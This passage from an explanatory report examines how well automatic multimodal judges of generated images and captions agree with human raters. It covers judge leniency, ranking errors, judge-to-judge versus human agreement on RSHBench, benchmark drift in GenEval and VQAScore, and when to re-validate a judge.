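The judge agreed with people on relevance to the prompt slightly better than a single person did. It agreed less well on visual defects, such as garbled text or extra limbs, and was too lenient about them by about a quarter of a step on the five-point scale. It was somewhat too strict on relevance and coherence, which offset this leniency, so its overall rating was only 0.02 too low. An average over all criteria would have hidden the leniency about defects.

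Good overall agreement also didn't guarantee the right ranking of generators. For images made from text alone, people rated UNO fifth of ten generators (0.78) and Infinity eighth (0.70). The judge scored Infinity slightly higher than UNO (0.73 versus 0.72).

The judge ranked images least accurately for the best generator, GPT-Image-1. Its rank correlation with people was 0.39 for those images, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the other nine generators. This is partly because people rated nearly all of GPT-Image-1's images highly, with an average of 0.91, and agreed less with each other about the remaining differences. The judge's average for the generator was 0.92, so it still estimated the generator's overall quality well.

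Judges can also agree with each other for reasons that people don't share. Lyu and colleagues showed three people and three multimodal judges 60 pairs of images and asked which image in each pair expressed a value more strongly, or whether they were about the same:

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with each other | 74% | 0.55 |
| People with each other | 54% | 0.30 |
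| Gemini with the human majority | 50% | 0.30 |
| Muse with the human majority | 37% | 0.14 |
| Luna with the human majority | 37% | 0.12 |

The human majority found the two images about the same in 30 pairs, but the judges' majority did so in only five. When people chose an image, the judges' majority usually chose the same one (22 of 30 pairs). Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether there was a difference.

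The strength of a cultural value is much more subjective than whether a caption mentions a bench that isn't in the image, and people agreed no better with each other than Gemini did with them. The low figures therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of hallucination judging. When the question was only whether an image contained evidence for a value, the automatic panel reached a kappa of 0.65 with people. People found evidence in 286 of 720 cases, and the panel found it in 187 of those, missing about a third. The panel also found evidence in 15 cases where people didn't, so its raw rate was 28%, compared with 40% for people.

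A higher judge score may also reflect an improvement that people don't notice. Mun and colleagues' method, EPIC, keeps editing or replacing an image until it passes a set of checks. On the DrawBench prompts, it raised the average VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896. In blind comparisons with four alternatives, including the unrefined images, people preferred EPIC's images for matching the prompt 46.7% to 54.1% of the time, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

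### Agreement with other judges is not enough

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, relied mainly on agreement between judges. Their benchmark, RSHBench, has 371 questions about satellite and aerial images. Three judges decided whether each model's answer and reasoning contained a hallucination, and a majority vote gave the final label. To measure a judge's reliability, the researchers compared it with the other two judges wherever those two agreed. They also had people label 100 answers:

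| Judge | Kappa with the other two judges | Kappa with people | Same verdict as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 95% |
| Qwen3-max | 0.81 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 0.57 | 0.32 | 67% |

Both comparisons rank the judges in the same order, but the first made Qwen3-max look almost as reliable as GPT-5.2. When compared with human judgments, Qwen3-max made five times as many mistakes as GPT-5.2. Comparing judges only where the other two agree also leaves out many of the ambiguous cases. In a majority vote, Qwen3-max and Gemini-3-pro can outvote GPT-5.2, the judge that agrees most with people.

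The choice of judge changed the models' ranking. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest hallucination rate of the eight models under Gemini-3-pro (66.6%) and the lowest under GPT-5.2 (48.5%). The small human check suggests that GPT-5.2's verdicts are more trustworthy here.

Gemini-3-pro came last in this comparison, although it had the best average among the judges Saito and colleagues tested on captions. Judging satellite images and written reasoning is a different task from judging single caption sentences, and yes-or-no verdicts depend on a threshold, unlike AUROC. A judge that people have validated on one task therefore needs another check before use on the other.

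### Benchmark drift

An automatic evaluation can lose touch with human judgment as the generators it scores change, which Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. They studied it in GenEval, which uses an object detector to find and count objects and CLIP to check colours. When GenEval came out in 2023, it agreed with people on 83% of images. For the new audit, people gave 23,226 labels to images from eight generators. The table shows the share of images that passed, in percent. The last column is a calculation for an imaginary evaluator that always passes 85% of correct images and 15% of wrong ones:

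| Generator | People | GenEval | Imaginary evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 80.2 |

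GenEval scored the oldest generator slightly too high and the newest 17.7 points too low. It ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked Gemini first, just ahead of Qwen-Image. Errors of this size matter because papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval.

However, the growing gap alone doesn't prove that GenEval is less accurate on newer images. The last column shows that much of the gap could have grown with GenEval's accuracy unchanged, because an evaluator's false passes offset its false rejections when most images are wrong, but there are few false passes to offset them when nearly all images are right.

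Better evidence comes from generators that people rated almost equally. After a language model expanded the prompts, people scored Flux, Bagel and Qwen-Image between 94.8% and 95.3%, while GenEval gave them 79.6%, 86.1% and 87.2%, respectively. An evaluator whose errors did not depend on the generator would have given all three nearly the same score.

An example from Kamath and colleagues suggests a cause. The detector learned from MSCOCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. It recognised a dining table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, but labelled one generated by Bagel as a bench and failed the image.

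Prompted judges don't use that detector, but they can have a similar problem. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three judges, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, which came out between August 2024 and September 2025. Each judge's AUROC was high for generators older than the judge and fell for newer ones. The overall pass rate doesn't directly affect AUROC, so this is clearer evidence of drift than the gap in GenEval scores. Newer generators' errors may also be subtler, but that alone wouldn't explain why AUROC began to fall later for newer judges.

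The fall was smaller with Soft-TIFA, which asks about each element separately. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a question about one element is less affected by changes in the overall look of images. They also warn that Soft-TIFA could drift in the same way over a longer period.

Mun and colleagues later had GPT-5.5 re-check 227 of EPIC's images that GenEval had failed. It judged 190 of them (83.7%) to be correct, including all 16 that had failed a two-object test and 29 of the 41 that had failed a colour test. This fits the human audit, but GPT-5.5 is also a multimodal judge. It may pass too many of these images because EPIC had already selected them with automatic checks, a problem that Bhatnagar found with other selected images.

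Of the images that GenEval failed, GPT-5.5 judged 83.7% to be correct. That share isn't GenEval's error rate, and it depends on how many images were correct in the first place. Mun and colleagues didn't re-check the images that GenEval had passed, so the result can't show how many of those were wrong. They left their GenEval scores unchanged.

### When to repeat the check

**A new judge version** needs a new check, but people don't have to relabel the items. Their labels describe the images and texts, so the tester can run the new version on the same items and recalculate its sensitivity and specificity. A score threshold chosen for the old version, such as 60, may also need to change.

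The provider of a closed model may change it without the user noticing. Kamath and colleagues recommend strong open models because GPT-4o keeps changing and OpenAI could withdraw it. Users of a closed model can run it regularly on a fixed set of labelled items and check which verdicts change. Some will change by chance, so it helps to run the set twice on the same day and count how many differ.

After **changing the prompt**, the tester can also reuse the old labels, unless the definition of a hallucination has changed. For example, if the new prompt accepts "teacher" for a man by a plain wall, people have to recheck the labels for such inferences. The tester should also set aside some labelled items and not look at them while improving the prompt. Otherwise the prompt may become tailored to the particular sentences in the test.

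**A new generator** requires new human labels, because its errors may be easier or harder to detect than those in the old sample. A major change in how someone uses a generator also requires new labels. When a language model expanded the prompts, the gap between GenEval's scores and human judgments grew from 10.1 to 15.7 points for Flux but shrank from 11.0 to 7.6 for Qwen-Image.
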